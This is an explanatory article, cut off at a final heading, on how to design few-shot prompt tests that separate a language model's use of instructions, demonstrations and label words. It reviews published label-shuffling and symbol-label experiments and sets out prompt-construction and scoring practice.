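# Telling whether a language model uses the instruction, the examples or the label words in few-shot tests

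## What a few-shot prompt tells a model, and why one score cannot show what it used

A large language model continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. To get the model to do a task, people write text whose natural continuation is the answer. One common way is the few-shot prompt, which shows the model some solved examples and then a new input. Here is one for a small sentiment task, sorting film reviews by whether the reviewer liked the film.

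```
Decide whether each film review is positive or negative.

The plot never wakes up.          ->  negative
Warm, funny and over too soon.    ->  positive
I left after twenty minutes.      ->  negative
I would see it again tomorrow.    ->
```

The top line is the instruction, which states the task. Each of the next three lines is a demonstration, a solved example that gives an input and its label. The labels also provide information, because "positive" and "negative" are relevant labels, ordinary English words whose meaning fits the task. A tester could instead use irrelevant labels, tokens with no meaning for the task, such as "foo" for every example of one class and "bar" for every example of the other. With either kind of label, the demonstrations show a label mapping, the rule for which label goes with which class.

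Researchers call it in-context learning when a model performs a task using material in its prompt, with no change to its parameters (the numbers set during training). The name implies that the model learns something from the examples, but whether it does has to be tested, and this is harder than it looks.

### Several routes to one answer

The right answer to the last line is "positive", and a model could get there in several ways. Delete the demonstrations, and the instruction still settles the task. Delete the instruction, and reviews next to the words "positive" and "negative" leave little doubt about what the writer wants. A model could even disregard which review carries which label. Film reviews on the left and sentiment words on the right are enough to suggest the task, and the word prior does the rest. (The word prior is the model's tendency, from training, to use a label word in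 its ordinary meaning. It can be very strong: Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found no case in which eight small open models took on exchanged label meanings from a few examples.)

If foo and bar replace the sentiment words and the instruction stays, the demonstrations only have to show which class is foo, because the instruction already names the two classes. One demonstration that the model can classify for itself is enough for that. If the instruction is removed too, the demonstrations have to show both what the classes are and which label goes with each, and the three here are not enough. Both foo reviews are full sentences and the bar review is a fragment, so "foo for full sentences" fits the demonstrations as well as "foo for bad reviews" does, but it gives the wrong answer on the last line.

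A model can therefore answer the original prompt correctly while ignoring any one of the three sources, and often any two. Testing on a thousand reviews instead of one does not help, because accuracy measures only how many answers are right, and the model would get much the same ones right whichever sources it used.

A model can also label cases accurately without being able to state the correct rule, even when the examples alone define the task. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, built 48 artificial rules over attributes with low, medium and high levels. They gave four instruction-tuned models (models with extra training in following instructions) 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to identify a single rule. The models often labelled new cases accurately but gave the wrong rule when asked for it, typically by including irrelevant attributes. They may still have used the correct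 rule without being able to put it into words, but their accuracy does not show whether they did.

### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, named two things that a model might be doing with demonstrations. Task recognition is identifying a familiar task from the kind of inputs and the kind of labels on show, and then applying what training already supplied. Task learning is picking up a label mapping from the pairs themselves, including a mapping that training never contained. An equation makes the difference exact. Write $D$ for the list of demonstrations, each input paired with its label, $X$ for the inputs alone and $L$ for the labels alone. When only task recognition is at work, the probability of a label $y$ for a new input $q$ satisfies

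$$P(y \mid q, D) = P(y \mid q, X, L).$$

The demonstrations in a few-shot prompt pair each input with a label. If a model would make the same predictions from those inputs and labels without knowing which went together, shuffling the labels among the demonstrations should change nothing. One way to test this is to break the pairing and see whether accuracy falls.

### What random labels cost

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) had already run a version of this test in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They used six language models, from 774 million parameters up to the 175 billion of GPT-3, and scored each in two ways, which they count as 12 models. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the input, and the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable. The tasks came from 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, though the two largest models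 were tested on only six. They compared prompts containing 16 demonstrations with correct labels, prompts containing 16 demonstrations with labels drawn uniformly at random from the task's own set, and prompts with no demonstrations.

Giving the demonstrations random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Min and colleagues concluded that a model may ignore the task that the demonstrations define and rely instead on what it learned in training.

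Two details of the design limit what can be concluded from this. First, the labels were random, so in a two-class task about half of them were still right. When every label was wrong, most of the benefit of demonstrations remained in three of the four comparisons that Min and colleagues report, but GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points in classification. Second, and more important here, the label words stayed in the prompt. The main experiments used bare templates without an instruction, but seeing a tweet followed by "hate" or "non-hate" largely reveals the task. When Min and colleagues replaced the label words with random English words, accuracy fell by a further 5 to 16 points under the direct method, so the original words had been providing information. Accuracy hardly changed under the channel method. But they also paired the random words with the inputs at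 random, so the experiment cannot show whether the models could have learned a consistent mapping from inputs to arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar".

Within months, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) replied in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that an average over datasets hid large differences between them. They used 17 classification datasets, mostly with the direct method and with plain accuracy as the score. They varied the share $s$ of correct labels from 0 to 100 percent and fitted the line $y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$ to the accuracy $y$. In their own set-up the slope was as high as 0.309, which means that accuracy was about 31 points higher with all labels right than with all labels wrong. Their results for single datasets are more instructive than the slope, and those below are accuracies in percent for SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and for a hate-speech dataset. "Shuffled" means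 that the demonstrations keep the same labels in a scrambled order.

| Dataset and model | No demonstrations | All correct | Shuffled | Random | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, GPT-J (6B) | 75.46 | 90.25 | 64.04 | 53.58 | 49.40 |
| SST-2, GPT-NeoX (20B) | 74.54 | 88.26 | 84.31 | 84.93 | 70.67 |
| Hate speech, GPT-J (6B) | 89.49 | 80.48 | 87.69 | 63.99 | 13.96 |

On the same film reviews, random labels took GPT-J almost down to the chance level, the accuracy of uniform guessing among the allowed labels, which is 50 percent here. GPT-NeoX lost about 3 points. Yoo and colleagues also express the loss as a share of what demonstrations add over none,

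$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{none}}},$$

clipped to lie between 0 and 1. For GPT-NeoX on SST-2 this comes to about 0.24. For GPT-J it comes to 2.48 before clipping, because random labels left the model worse off than no demonstrations did.

Wrong labels seem to have made GPT-J give the same answer to almost every review, so the fall in its score does not prove that it learned from the pairs. With every label wrong, it scored 49.40, and its macro-F1, a measure that penalises neglect of a class, was 33.73. A program that gave the same answer to every review would get almost exactly these two numbers. A model that had learned the reversed mapping would score far below 50.

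In the hate-speech dataset, one class is so common that always choosing it scores 89.49. Drawing labels uniformly at random therefore changes the proportions of labels in the prompt as well as their pairing with the inputs. Shuffling the labels changes only the pairing, and GPT-J did better with shuffled labels than with correct ones, so much of the drop in the hate-speech row comes from the changed proportions. Yoo and colleagues suspected this and reran the imbalanced datasets with balanced demonstrations. Average slopes of 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX remained, so their objection still holds, though less strongly than the most extreme rows suggest.

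Pan and colleagues found that model size and the number of demonstrations explained part of the disagreement. They tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and demonstrations were added, though even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. With correct labels, accuracy rose, so the gap between correct and random labels, which Min and colleagues had found to be small, grew with scale. A third condition gave no instruction and used numbers, letters or symbols as labels. The mapping from labels to classes changed with every prompt because models tended to associate "0" with negative. Small models performed poorly in this condition. With 32 demonstrations, the largest models did better with these meaningless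 labels than with relevant labels assigned at random.

This is good evidence that large models were already using the pairs in 2023. What they learned from them is less certain. Pan and colleagues concede that a model may match the pattern in the demonstrations to a concept it already has, in effect recognising sentiment and then learning which symbol stands for it. Their results fit that explanation, since accuracy with abstract labels rose steeply for sentiment and much less for natural language inference, the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

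*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning via Attention Head Analysis* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) later looked for the distinction inside Llama 3, Qwen and Yi models, and found largely separate sets of attention heads for recognition and for learning. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the text. The paper defines recognition more narrowly, as picking out the set of candidate labels, so its result may not apply to the broader sense.

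### What irrelevant instructions cost

Researchers had also questioned whether models use the instruction. For *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates by hand for natural language inference. Some gave a proper instruction, some gave a misleading one, such as asking whether the text was sports news, others inserted an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock, and a few added no words at all. When the answers were "yes" and "no", models learned as fast from the irrelevant templates as from the proper ones, at every number of examples tested.

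Results for misleading templates were more mixed. The 3-billion-parameter version of T0, an instruction-tuned model, did as well with mildly misleading wording as with accurate wording, but significantly worse with extremely misleading wording when given between 8 and 128 examples. GPT-3 with 16 demonstrations scored practically the same with every template that contained words, and below 50 percent with templates that contained none.

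Only GPT-3 received its examples as demonstrations in a prompt. The other models were fine-tuned on the examples, meaning that further training changed their parameters. Most of these results therefore describe how fast a model trains under a given wording, which is related to in-context learning but not the same. The comparison also has the same weakness as the sentiment prompt. If sixteen solved examples are already enough to identify the task, adding a useless sentence does not lower accuracy, and equal accuracy cannot show whether a model was unable to follow the instruction or did not need it.

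The results without any examples are harder to explain away. T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, scored 78 percent both with a proper instruction and with "Is that grammatically correct?" placed between the two sentences. It would have scored 52.7 percent if it had been judging grammar. The wording still had some effect, since T0++ was the only model whose accuracy differed significantly between the proper instructions and every other kind of template.

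### Why removing one cue at a time is not enough

All these experiments measure a cue's importance by spoiling it and seeing how far the score falls. This works only when each cue contributes something the others do not. Two imaginary models, with invented scores, show the problem. Model A learns the mapping only from the pairs. Model B follows the instruction if there is one and otherwise relies on the label words. It learns little from the pairs except which token goes with which known class. Both models score 90 percent on the full prompt, and both still score 90 when the instruction is removed, or when it is kept and the labels are changed to foo and bar. A tester who stops there will conclude that neither the instruction nor the label words matter to either model. But when the instruction is removed and the labels are replaced in the same test, A still scores 90 while B drops to 55.

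Real prompts do overlap in this way. Yoo and colleagues found that correct labels mattered less when the template described the task in more detail. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) traced instructions and demonstrations of the same tasks through Llama models and found that the overlap was partial. The 20 attention heads that mattered most for instructions and the 20 that mattered most for demonstrations had seven in common in the 3-billion-parameter models and four in the 8-billion-parameter models. Giving a model the internal signals from both instructions and demonstrations usually worked better than giving it either alone, although in some models doubling one signal worked about as well.

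Spoiling several cues only together also fails to show which one the model used. Pan and colleagues' abstract condition removed both the instruction-like wording and the meaning of the labels, so the drop in score from the normal prompt to the abstract one cannot be divided between the two. Webson and Pavlick came closer to separating the cues by combining their templates with 13 sets of answer words. T0 often did much better with a misleading template and the answer words "yes" and "no" than with a proper instruction and the answer words "cat" and "dog". An experiment that varied only the templates could not have shown this.

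Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, describe the task in an ordinary prompt as "redundantly defined" by instructions and label words, so a model need not use the examples. Their evaluation keeps the examples and tests four prompts, with or without an instruction and with relevant or irrelevant labels. Models A and B differ on the prompt that has neither an instruction nor relevant labels.

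## Writing the four prompts

The four prompts form a four-cell design, and the hard part is making sure that only the instruction and the labels differ between cells. Wei and colleagues gave every instruction, all the templates, sample prompts and the accuracy on each task for their May 2023 test, so a reader can check this. Their test, in which two things went wrong, is a good worked example.

### One item in all four cells

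The film-review prompt needs fixing first because only its negative reviews were full sentences. In the version below, each class has one full sentence and one fragment. The new instruction also names the task without using the words "positive" and "negative", for reasons explained later with the results of Wei and colleagues.

With an instruction and relevant labels:

```
Decide what each reviewer thought of the film.

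Warm, funny and over too soon.      ->  positive
The plot never wakes up.            ->  negative
We laughed all the way home.        ->  positive
Two dull hours in a cold cinema.    ->  negative
I would see it again tomorrow.      ->
```

With relevant labels only:

```
Warm, funny and over too soon.      ->  positive
The plot never wakes up.            ->  negative
We laughed all the way home.        ->  positive
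Two dull hours in a cold cinema.    ->  negative
I would see it again tomorrow.      ->
```

With an instruction and irrelevant labels:

```
Decide what each reviewer thought of the film.

Warm, funny and over too soon.      ->  bar
The plot never wakes up.            ->  foo
We laughed all the way home.        ->  bar
Two dull hours in a cold cinema.    ->  foo
I would see it again tomorrow.      ->
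```

With neither:

```
Warm, funny and over too soon.      ->  bar
The plot never wakes up.            ->  foo
We laughed all the way home.        ->  bar
Two dull hours in a cold cinema.    ->  foo
I would see it again tomorrow.      ->
```

The right answer is "positive" in the first two prompts and "bar" in the other two. All four prompts have the same five reviews in the same order. They also share a template, the fixed text around each input and label, which here is just an arrow.

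### Choosing the tasks

The task has to have a small set of fixed answers, since there is no way to swap a free-form answer for a symbol. It should also be new to the model. A model that trained on a dataset may recognise its inputs and recall the classes, whatever the prompt leaves out. Wei and colleagues tested Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models with instruction tuning on about 1,800 tasks, and picked 11 public datasets from outside that collection. They capped each dataset at 100 test items, which gave 704 in all:

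- 100 sentences to sort into subjective and objective (the dataset SUBJ)
- 100 tweets that may contain hate speech
- 254 tweets in four sets, with a stance for or against abortion, atheism, feminism or Hillary Clinton, or with none
- 50 items each on adverse drug events, court rulings that overrule earlier ones, unfair terms of service, complaints on Twitter, and the kind of institution that a research paper came from (the last is the dataset SOT)

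Many companies do not publish their models' training data, so a tester often cannot rule out that a current model was trained on old public datasets like these. Newly written items are safer.

The labels chosen as relevant must also carry information about the task. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) tested decision models, which choose among options that each have a label and a definition. For one of them, laya-td, deleting the labels and keeping the definitions lowered accuracy from 84.87 to 80.67 percent on classification tasks with informative class names. On a policy benchmark whose labels carried no information about the policy, the same deletion raised accuracy from 74.20 to 89.14 percent. A four-cell test on that benchmark, with its own labels as the relevant ones, would compare one set of irrelevant labels with another.

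Informative label names can also make little difference once the prompt includes examples. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), the decision model Jev scored 91.4 percent with meaningful names and 91.0 percent with neutral identifiers on the 20 kinds of bank-customer request that it confused most. A small pilot run will show whether label names affect the score on a given task.

Relevant labels also differ in how much of the task they reveal. "Hate" and "not hate" make the task almost explicit, but "favor", "against" and "none" don't show what the writer is in favour of, so a model has to infer that from the tweets. The prompt with relevant labels and no instruction is therefore harder for the stance tasks because of the labels, not the model.

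Finally, someone should read a few finished prompts. Wei and colleagues print a sample prompt for SOT, with irrelevant labels and no instruction, that includes the same paper twice. Its two institutions, a company and a university, appear in opposite orders, and the label changes with the order. The label seems to depend on which institution is listed first, and the model has to infer this from twelve demonstrations. One of the twelve, from a Japanese semiconductor research project, has the symbol for "university". A low score on such a prompt may reflect the data more than the model's ability to learn from demonstrations.

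### Writing the instruction

Wei and colleagues wrote one sentence per task, such as "Read the following tweet and determine its stance on abortion." They put it before every input, including the ones in the demonstrations. With four demonstrations per class, a two-class prompt contains the sentence nine times and a three-class prompt thirteen times.

Repeating the instruction has the advantage of giving every block of the prompt the same form and placing the last copy right beside the new input. This position seems to matter. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, tested LLaMA models and their instruction-tuned Alpaca versions in 1,536 combinations of prompt and model settings. The wording attached to the new input affected the models' behaviour by far the most, while the wording attached to the demonstrations had a small but reliable effect.

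An instruction that appears only once, though, is easier to remove, because the demonstrations stay the same. It also keeps the prompts closer in length. It is unclear whether extra copies add evidence about the task. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) models one instruction copied to several positions as a single piece of evidence, but allows that different wordings may count separately. Repeating the instruction also repeats any flaw in its wording. For a first test, one copy at the top is simpler. A second run with the instruction beside the new input can show whether its position changes the result.

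One wording of an instruction is not enough, because the result may not hold for other wordings. In the experiments of Weber and colleagues, the effect of the instruction for the new input varied more from one set-up to another than the effect of any other factor. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) used three wordings per task for each kind of instruction it tested, and changed only the opening line.

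Reusing existing templates can cause two problems in a four-cell test. The templates of Weber and colleagues could differ in their allowed answers as well as their wording, which would mix up the test's two factors. The sentiment prompts in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* all contain the line "Return only one word: positive or negative." That line is harmless in a study that varies only the opening line, but in a four-cell test it would leave an instruction in the cells meant to have none and ask for the wrong words in the cells with irrelevant labels.

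### Choosing the symbols

Wei and colleagues collected about 300,000 symbols to use as irrelevant labels. The symbols were of three types: integers, strings of letters, and English words from public word lists. They used about 30,000 to train models on arbitrary labels and kept the other 270,000 for testing, so that no model was tested on a symbol it had been trained on. To choose a label, they picked a type at random and then a symbol of that type. In their sample prompts, "69651" stands for objective sentences and "BNDQ" for subjective ones, while "lagoon" stands for sentences that concern an adverse drug event and "EMQZ" for sentences that do not.

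Two months earlier, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) had instead used one pair, "Foo" and "Bar", by default, with similar results for other unrelated labels. A single pair makes prompts easy to read and mistakes easy to spot. But if a model links one of the two symbols with one of the classes, as Pan and colleagues found with "0" and negative sentiment, the link affects every answer in the test. Drawing from a large pool averages these links out, but the prompts vary more, and nobody can check a quarter of a million symbols for stray meanings. A reasonable compromise is a list of perhaps twenty pairs that a person has read through, with each pair used both ways round, so that "foo" means negative in half the prompts and positive in the other half.

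Real words look more like answers than nonsense strings do, but their meanings can suggest the wrong class. One training prompt that Wei and colleagues print sorts news into four classes and uses "european" as the symbol for sports. The prompt also contains a story about General Motors' European unit, labeled with the symbol for world news, and one about the European Commission, labeled with the symbol for business. In both stories, the word "European" matches the symbol for sports, which is the wrong class. Nonsense strings mostly avoid this problem, though a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) may split them into several pieces.

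Mixing the types can bias the model toward one class regardless of the input, because a word like "lagoon" may be easier to produce than "EMQZ". Both symbols in a pair should therefore be of the same type and have the same number of tokens. Each must also stand for the same class throughout the prompt, unlike the random English words that Min and colleagues used.

### Fixing the demonstrations

The safest approach is to draw and order the demonstrations for a test item before changing their labels. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how models classify political texts. They selected the example texts before relabelling them, and used the same texts in the same order across their conditions.

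A tester could instead draw new demonstrations for each cell. Over enough draws this gives the same averages, but it adds noise to every comparison. Demonstrations differ a lot in how useful they are, so this noise could easily hide the effect of an instruction. When Mishra and colleagues classified sentences from party manifestos with Mistral-7B, a small open model, examples similar to the test sentence gave a weighted F1 of 0.551 and random examples gave 0.396. (F1 combines how many members of a class the model finds with how often it is right when it names that class, and weighted F1 averages the class scores by class size.)

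Choosing similar examples for each item is a bad idea in this test, because their labels can nearly reveal the answer. Mishra and colleagues took a simple vote among the labels of the retrieved examples, without a language model. On two of their three datasets, the vote recovered 74 to 93 percent of the gain the examples had given Mistral. With such examples, a model can copy the most common symbol among them without learning what it stands for. Random draws with equal numbers per class are better suited to this test.

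The last choices are how many demonstrations to use and whether every test item gets the same ones. For their tests with "Foo" and "Bar", Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues drew a fresh set for each item, with 16 demonstrations per class by default. The test of May 2023 used four per class. Using one set for the whole test is cheaper to run, but then any accidental feature of the demonstrations, such as the full sentences in the original film-review prompt, affects every answer. Drawing a fresh set for each item avoids this, and using that set in all four of the item's cells keeps the comparison exact. With more demonstrations, fewer wrong rules fit them all, which matters most when the prompt has neither an instruction nor relevant labels.

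### Holding everything else constant

The rest of the prompt must be the same in all four versions, down to the line breaks, and so must the processing around it. In their paired comparisons, Mishra and colleagues report using the same texts, menu of allowed labels, category order, method of generating output and program for reading the answer from it. In another comparison, they replaced written definitions with demonstrations but also changed the instruction sentence to match the prompt's new contents. They conclude that this comparison does not isolate the effect of definitions.

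Length is harder to match. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) builds groups of four sentences from two binary factors, much like the four cells, and its test sentences are all 15 tokens long under each of three tokenizers. This is practical for short artificial sentences. With film reviews and ordinary label words, a tester can at least choose symbols with as many tokens as the words they replace.

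A program can check the finished prompts by taking the four versions of one item, putting the original words back in place of the symbols, and deleting the instruction wherever it occurs. The four texts should then be identical, character for character. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* gives an example of a similar check on results. When the labels were deleted from the text sent to three models, the requests with accurate, arbitrary and misleading labels gave exactly the same accuracy, because they had become the same input.

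### A template that changes with the instruction

The prompts of Wei and colleagues would fail this check. Prompts without an instruction used one of ten templates at random. These included "Input:" and "Output:", a bare arrow, "Student:" and "Teacher:", and one that put the label after "Symbol:". Prompts with an instruction always used the same template, which put the instruction and the input after "Question:" and the label after "Answer:".

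Adding the instruction therefore also changed the format. Write $a_1(\text{QA})$ for the accuracy with an instruction in the question-and-answer template, $a_0(t)$ for the accuracy without one in template $t$, and $\bar a_0$ for the average of $a_0(t)$ over the ten templates. The difference that Wei and colleagues measured splits into two parts:

$$a_1(\text{QA}) - \bar a_0 = \big[a_1(\text{QA}) - a_0(\text{QA})\big] + \big[a_0(\text{QA}) - \bar a_0\big].$$

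The first bracket is the effect of the instruction. The second is the difference in accuracy between the question-and-answer template and the average template. Its size cannot be calculated from the published accuracies, and it could have either sign. An instruction-tuned model was probably trained on many question-and-answer prompts and few student-and-teacher ones, which would favour the cells with an instruction. But the word "Symbol:" is a useful hint when the labels are arbitrary, and only prompts without an instruction contained it. Since that hint matters more for irrelevant labels than for relevant ones, the second bracket may also differ between the two kinds of label, which would distort the interaction between the cues as well.

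Template words can have large effects even on recent models. *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.5 answered 500 questions with a misleading answer in the prompt. The model adopted that answer 95.6 percent of the time after the lead-in "Instruction:", 72.4 percent with no lead-in and 11.4 percent after "Example:". This was a different kind of test, so the figures do not estimate the error in the 2023 results, but they do show that such words are more than formatting.

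The records of the 2023 test could partly settle the matter. For each kind of label, about 70 of the 704 prompts without an instruction must have used the question-and-answer template by chance. Comparing only those prompts with their counterparts would remove the second bracket, though the sample would be small.

### Answer words inside the instruction

The instruction for SUBJ is "Is the following sentence subjective or objective?" In the cell with irrelevant labels, the correct answers are symbols such as "69651" and "BNDQ". The prompt contains the question nine times, eight of them followed by a symbol as the answer. A model that replies "objective" has followed the instruction and may well have classified the sentence correctly, but it gets no credit. The instruction for SOT has the same defect, since it tells the model to classify an institution "as a university, company, or research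 institute".

If this lowers accuracy, adding the instruction to prompts with irrelevant labels should help less on these two tasks than on the others, or even do harm. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, calculated from the published results for each task. Positive numbers mean the model did better with the instruction. Flan-cont-PaLM-62B is a 62-billion-parameter model whose first stage of training used more text.

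| Task | Class names in the instruction | Flan-PaLM-8B | Flan-PaLM-62B | Flan-cont-PaLM-62B | Flan-PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity (SUBJ) | both | −7 | −12 | −27 | +7 |
| Institution (SOT) | all three | −22 | −18 | +10 | +20 |
| Overruling | one, then "or not" | 0 | +2 | +10 | +32 |
| Hate speech | one | −5 | +7 | −5 | +5 |
| Adverse drug event | one | +12 | +14 | +20 | +12 |
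| Unfair terms | one | +4 | +18 | +18 | +4 |
| Complaint | one | +4 | +8 | −8 | +16 |
| Stance: abortion | none | +1.5 | +15.2 | +16.7 | +6.1 |
| Stance: atheism | none | −2.0 | +3.8 | +1.9 | +11.5 |
| Stance: feminism | none | +4.4 | +16.4 | +14.9 | +13.4 |
| Stance: Clinton | none | −10.2 | +17.4 | +5.8 | +11.6 |

Flan-PaLM-62B's results match the prediction exactly. The instruction lowered its accuracy from 63 to 51 percent on SUBJ and from 48 to 30 percent on SOT, and raised it on the other nine tasks. Two tasks chosen at random from the eleven would be this pair one time in 55.

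The scores of two other models add to the case because they are well below chance. With the instruction, Flan-cont-PaLM-62B scored 32 percent on SUBJ, where guessing between the two symbols gives 50, and Flan-PaLM-8B scored 12 percent on SOT, where guessing gives 33.3. A model that is only confused about the mapping should score near chance. To score this far below it, a model has to learn the mapping wrongly or give answers outside the allowed set, such as the words in the instruction. It also fits that none of the four models lost accuracy on either task once Wei and colleagues had trained them on prompts with arbitrary labels.

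Still, this reading is an inference, because the results are accuracies and do not show what the models wrote when they were wrong. Several entries in the table also count against it. Flan-cont-PaLM-62B gained 10 points on SOT. Both that model and the 8B model lost accuracy on some tasks whose instructions do not list the options. "Overruling or not" comes close to listing both answers, yet no model in the table did worse with it. The 540B model gained on all eleven tasks, so if the leak is real, it did not prevent the largest model from improving.

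The samples are also small. If the answers in the two cells are treated as independent, each drop of the 62B model is a little under two standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance variation), and the one-in-55 figure comes from the best-fitting of four models. The evidence is better for SUBJ than for SOT. Three of the four models dropped on SUBJ, and the loss of 27 points is about four standard errors. After extra ordinary instruction tuning, the two 62-billion-parameter models still lost 13 and 25 points on SUBJ, while neither lost any on SOT. But SUBJ's instruction is also the only one phrased as a question, which may lead models to reply in the instruction's own words more than "classify" does. A count of the invalid answers would show whether the models were writing "subjective" and "objective".

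### Repairs

Drawing one template for each test item and using it in all four cells solves the template problem. This works with all ten of Wei and colleagues' templates, because an instruction can go on its own line above the demonstrations in any of them. The instruction should have no heading such as "Instruction:", which would add another difference between the two cells with an instruction and the two without.

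Even then, a prompt with an instruction is longer than one without, and it opens with a sentence. A neutral sentence of the same length in the other two cells takes care of both differences:

```
Decide what each reviewer thought of the film.
Read each line and then complete the last.
```

Both lines have eight words, and a tester should adjust them until they also have the same number of tokens in the model under test. The neutral sentence must not mention films, reviewers or opinions. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* applies the same principle to small models trained on arithmetic tasks. The prompts in each pair have identical lengths, positions and demonstrations, and differ only in which task the instructions favour.

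An instruction for some other task makes a poor neutral sentence in a few-shot prompt, because it would contradict the demonstrations and the cell would then measure how a model handles the conflict. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), which studies how models use the language that a passage is written in, has a control of this sort that keeps the format but asks whether the passage contains a question mark. That works when the control question has its own right answer. If resources allow, a further pair of cells with no opening sentence would show how much adding any sentence changes the score, whatever its meaning.

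The remaining fix is to write instructions that name the task but not the labels. Wei and colleagues' four stance instructions already do this. For SOT, "Classify the institution by the kind of organisation it is" would work. SUBJ is harder, because "Decide whether the sentence states a fact or an opinion" introduces two new answer words. "Classify each sentence by the kind of statement it makes" avoids them but is vaguer, so the model has to infer more of the task from the demonstrations. Some loss of precision is unavoidable, and a tester should use the same wording with relevant and irrelevant labels so that the loss affects both.

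Leaving out the list of answers can also hurt performance. *Did You Read the Instructions?* (2023) removed parts of task instructions one at a time and found that losing the list of labels hurt most on tasks whose label words had not appeared in the model's training. Arbitrary symbols are an extreme case of such labels. A tester who wants to keep a list can add a line with the labels in use, "Answer with foo or bar" in two cells and "Answer with positive or negative" in the other two. The demonstrations already show those labels, so the line adds no information about the task. It has to go into all four cells because even a bare list can change the results. When Mishra and colleagues added one to prompts that already had demonstrations, Mistral's weighted F1 on the test sets fell by 0.036 on one dataset and 0.020 on another, while the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model hardly changed.

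## Scoring the answers: chance levels, invalid answers and label bias

After running the four prompts, the tester still has to decide which outputs count as right. Two methods are common. In free generation, the model writes a continuation and a program searches it for one of the allowed labels. In label comparison, the model writes nothing, and the tester takes the allowed label with the highest probability under the model as its answer. The same model can fail under one method and pass under the other.

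### Written answers and label probabilities

In the film-review prompt with an instruction and irrelevant labels, the right answer is "bar". A model might give "positive" a probability of 0.90, "bar" 0.04 and "foo" 0.01. Under free generation, it will nearly always write "positive", which is invalid and scores zero. Label comparison uses only the probabilities of "foo" and "bar", so the model's answer is scored as correct because "bar" is more probable.

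Liu (2026) reports a gap this wide in *In-Context Fixation*. Small base models (models without instruction tuning) had to name the animal that fit a short description, choosing from dog, cat, bird and fish. With no demonstrations, Llama-3.2-1B gave the correct word a probability of about 0.2 percent, yet its accuracy by label comparison was 95 percent.

Label comparison can also miss a right answer. If a chat model writes "The right label here is bar", its first token is "The", so the ranking of "foo" and "bar" as first tokens may have little to do with its answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities were a poor guide to what instruction-tuned models wrote on multiple-choice questions, and that they depended more on the prompt's format.

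Label comparison made sense for older models. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that base models such as GPT-3 followed instructions too poorly for their free text to be interpreted. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) still prefers the method because it needs no program to find the answer and gives the same result every time. However, the model cannot reason in writing before it answers, and *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that this lowered performance considerably. For current chat models, free generation is closer to how people use them. Label comparison is a useful second score where the provider reveals probabilities, because a large gap between the two scores in one cell suggests that the model can sort the inputs but does not use the labels.

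### Chance for a mixed set of tasks

Guessing uniformly among $K$ labels is right $1/K$ of the time. Wei and colleagues averaged accuracy over eleven tasks, six with two classes and five with three, so their chance level is

$$\frac{6 \times 50 + 5 \times 33.3}{11} = 42.4 \text{ percent}.$$

This gives every task the same weight, as their average does. Pooling all 704 test items would give 42.8 percent, because 400 of the items belong to two-class tasks. The difference is small here, but a chance level should always use the same weights as the score it is compared with.

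A model can average at chance without guessing. With an instruction and irrelevant labels, Flan-PaLM-8B averaged 42.4 percent, which is exactly chance. Its scores ranged from 12 percent on SOT, which sorts institutions into three kinds, to 62 percent on court rulings, where chance is 50. The very low score on SOT offset modest success on other tasks.

Always naming the most common class often scores higher than guessing. If class $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the items, uniform guessing scores $\sum_k \pi_k / K = 1/K$ whatever the shares are, while naming class $k$ every time scores $\pi_k$. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) includes a scoring rule that ignores the question and picks whichever answer is most probable after a fixed phrase. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, this rule scored 62.2 percent with two sizes of GPT-3 and 37.8 percent with the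 other two, depending on which answer the model gave the higher probability. On CB, a three-class dataset, it scored 8.9 percent with all four, because the most probable answer was a rare class.

On BoolQ, ordinary label comparison with the smallest of these models scored 58.5 percent, which is above chance but lower than a program would score by always answering with the more common word. A constant answer scores exactly $1/K$ if the tester uses equal numbers of test items per class, or computes the accuracy within each class and averages the results.

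Free generation also complicates the chance level. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, corrects its structured answers for chance but not its free-form ones, because open text has no uniform distribution to guess from. A few-shot classification prompt falls between the two, since it allows only two or three labels but the model can write anything. The chance level is the score from guessing only among the allowed labels, so a model that sometimes gives other answers can score below it.

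### What a score below chance can mean

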